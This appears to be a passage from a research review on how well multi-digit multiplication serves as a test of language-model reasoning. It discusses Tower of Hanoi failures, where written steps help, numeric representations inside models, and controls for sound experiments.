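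Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves in the Tower of Hanoi must have become less reliable in larger puzzles, as GPT-4's written steps did in longer multiplications. If half of the attempts at a larger puzzle had gone wrong by move 40, a constant error rate would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, the model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 58% of the time, but it was nearly perfect at five disks.

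Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. In River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, and the hardest puzzles were those with very few possible solutions.

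Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues found that models given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same puzzle size, and took this as evidence that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is a problem of execution, not an inability to reason. The Tower of Hanoi result supports this narrower description, since having the procedure did not help. The same explanation may not apply to River Crossing, which requires a search for the right moves.

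*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Its method gives each move to a separate model call, takes a vote among several answers and discards suspicious ones. This shows that single moves can be made reliable enough for such a long task, but not that a model could organise the task by itself. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy from the start and has them write both the move and the resulting position, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from carrying out a right one badly.

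In written multiplication, longer numbers require both more steps and larger sums, so if accuracy falls, the score alone doesn't show which is responsible. The Tower of Hanoi has the same problem. Answer length matters much less when a model gives the product directly, because the product of two n-digit numbers has at most 2n digits.

### Where written steps help

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched 110 papers presented at conferences in 2024 and collected 1,218 comparisons between answers with written steps and direct answers. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

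They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues tested how written steps helped by having models turn word problems into short programs, as plans. The programs improved the models' answers little when the models had to answer directly from them. The models did much better when they worked through the program step by step, and usually best when a computer ran it. The main benefit of written steps was therefore in execution, or carrying out the plan, which is the part of reasoning that multiplication isolates. Multiplication is thus a good example of the tasks on which steps helped most in 2024, but a poor guide to other tasks.

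Those models wrote out steps because a prompt told them to. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length, and the benefits have spread. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained pairs of models on the same questions, one with ordinary answers and the other with long reasoning before each answer. These are the average scores for models with seven billion parameters:

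| Tasks | Ordinary answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 63.9 | 85.7 |
| General, open-ended | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| General, multiple choice | 79.1 | 84.2 |

Long reasoning helped most in mathematics, but it also helped on general tasks, such as answering questions about a text. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did worse on general multiple-choice questions with reasoning than without it. In 2026, Patel and colleagues also found a large benefit from reasoning on their mixed problems. Gemma 4 31B scored about one unit lower with reasoning switched off, on a scale where all the tested systems span roughly three units.

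Reasoning doesn't always help, even on exact tasks with symbols. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters of a text. Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning than without it, while Gemma 4 31B did equally well with or without it on four tasks that it could already do almost perfectly. Written steps may add little on those four tasks because the model can already do them without steps, as with 12 × 3.

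Longer reasoning can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what different people in a story believe, wrong answers were concentrated among the longest responses, especially on the most complex set of questions. The paper attributes the errors to the long reasoning itself, but difficult questions could also cause both long responses and wrong answers.

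### Results that do carry over

Some findings about the internals of small multiplication networks also hold for much larger models. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues arranges the ten digits on a prism by their remainders after division by 2 and 5. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found that language models use repeating patterns of this kind to add. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, could read a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

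The repeating patterns alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful. Fu and colleagues found them even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, also had strong patterns with period 10, but a probe predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. A transformer trained on the same text scored 85 on the same test, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

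Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When long numbers were split into several tokens, the networks always learned to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When each number was a single token, the result depended on the training method and the random seed. In base 15, the networks represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. So the circular codes come from the number system and the form of the task, as well as from ordinary text. Models represent months and weekdays in a similar way, but these codes do not show how a model plans or weighs evidence.

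A network can fail because of its training even when it has the capacity to succeed. Bai and colleagues showed this for multiplication with two networks of the same design, and the work on parity supports it with proofs. The same conclusion applies to other kinds of reasoning, because a single network that succeeds shows that its design allows success. We should therefore not take a failure after one kind of training as evidence of what a network can never do. But training a network on intermediate results, as Bai and colleagues did with column totals, may not work for other kinds of reasoning, because for most of them nobody has a list of the intermediate results.

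### Controls for a sound experiment

Many of the disagreements about multiplication come from experiments that differed in several ways at once. These controls would prevent the most common errors:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Keep test pairs out of the training data, in both orders | Counting remembered products as calculated ones |
| State whether the training problems had one length or several | Blaming the network's design for a lack of easy problems, or mistaking practised lengths for new ones |
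| State how numbers are split into tokens | Mistaking trouble with the notation for trouble with arithmetic |
| State the order of the digits | Mistaking the difficulty of finding the leading digit first for an inability to multiply |
| Use equal amounts of training compute | Crediting written steps with a gain that comes from more computation |
| Repeat the training with several random seeds | Treating a lucky or unlucky run as typical |
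| Rule out tools and hidden steps | Crediting the network with a calculator's answer, or with direct answering when it wrote out steps |
| Add a second task | Presenting a fact about multiplication as a fact about reasoning |

Training on written steps takes more compute per problem than training on answers alone. A 4 × 4 problem with its answer is about 17 tokens long, and the steps add 46, so an example with steps takes nearly four times as much computation. In the experiments of Boizard and colleagues, the reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. With the same training compute, a larger model trained on ordinary answers did at least as well as a smaller one trained to reason. Extra compute is unlikely to explain why written steps help with multiplication, since the network that Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone failed even with many more passes through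 the data.

A single training run can be misleading, even on an easy task. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on three-digit addition twice, changing only the random seed, and one network learned to solve new problems while the other never did.

A commercial model may still reason when told not to. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested four models and found that they followed this instruction least often on science and mathematics questions, where their accuracy was highest and their compliance scores ranged from 0.3% to 36.4%. Experimenters should therefore check the replies for reasoning and report how many they discarded. They can also run an open model themselves to make sure that it has no calculator.

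The second task should differ from multiplication in the property the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. Nested arithmetic would test whether a result holds when the steps must be done in order, and a puzzle with an unfamiliar solution would test planning. Even training on more varied mathematics does not always transfer to other tasks. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that training models only on worked mathematics solutions lowered their scores on seven or eight general reasoning tasks, depending on the form of the solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also improved scores on most tasks outside mathematics, whereas models trained to copy solutions to the same problems often got worse at tasks that require no reasoning.
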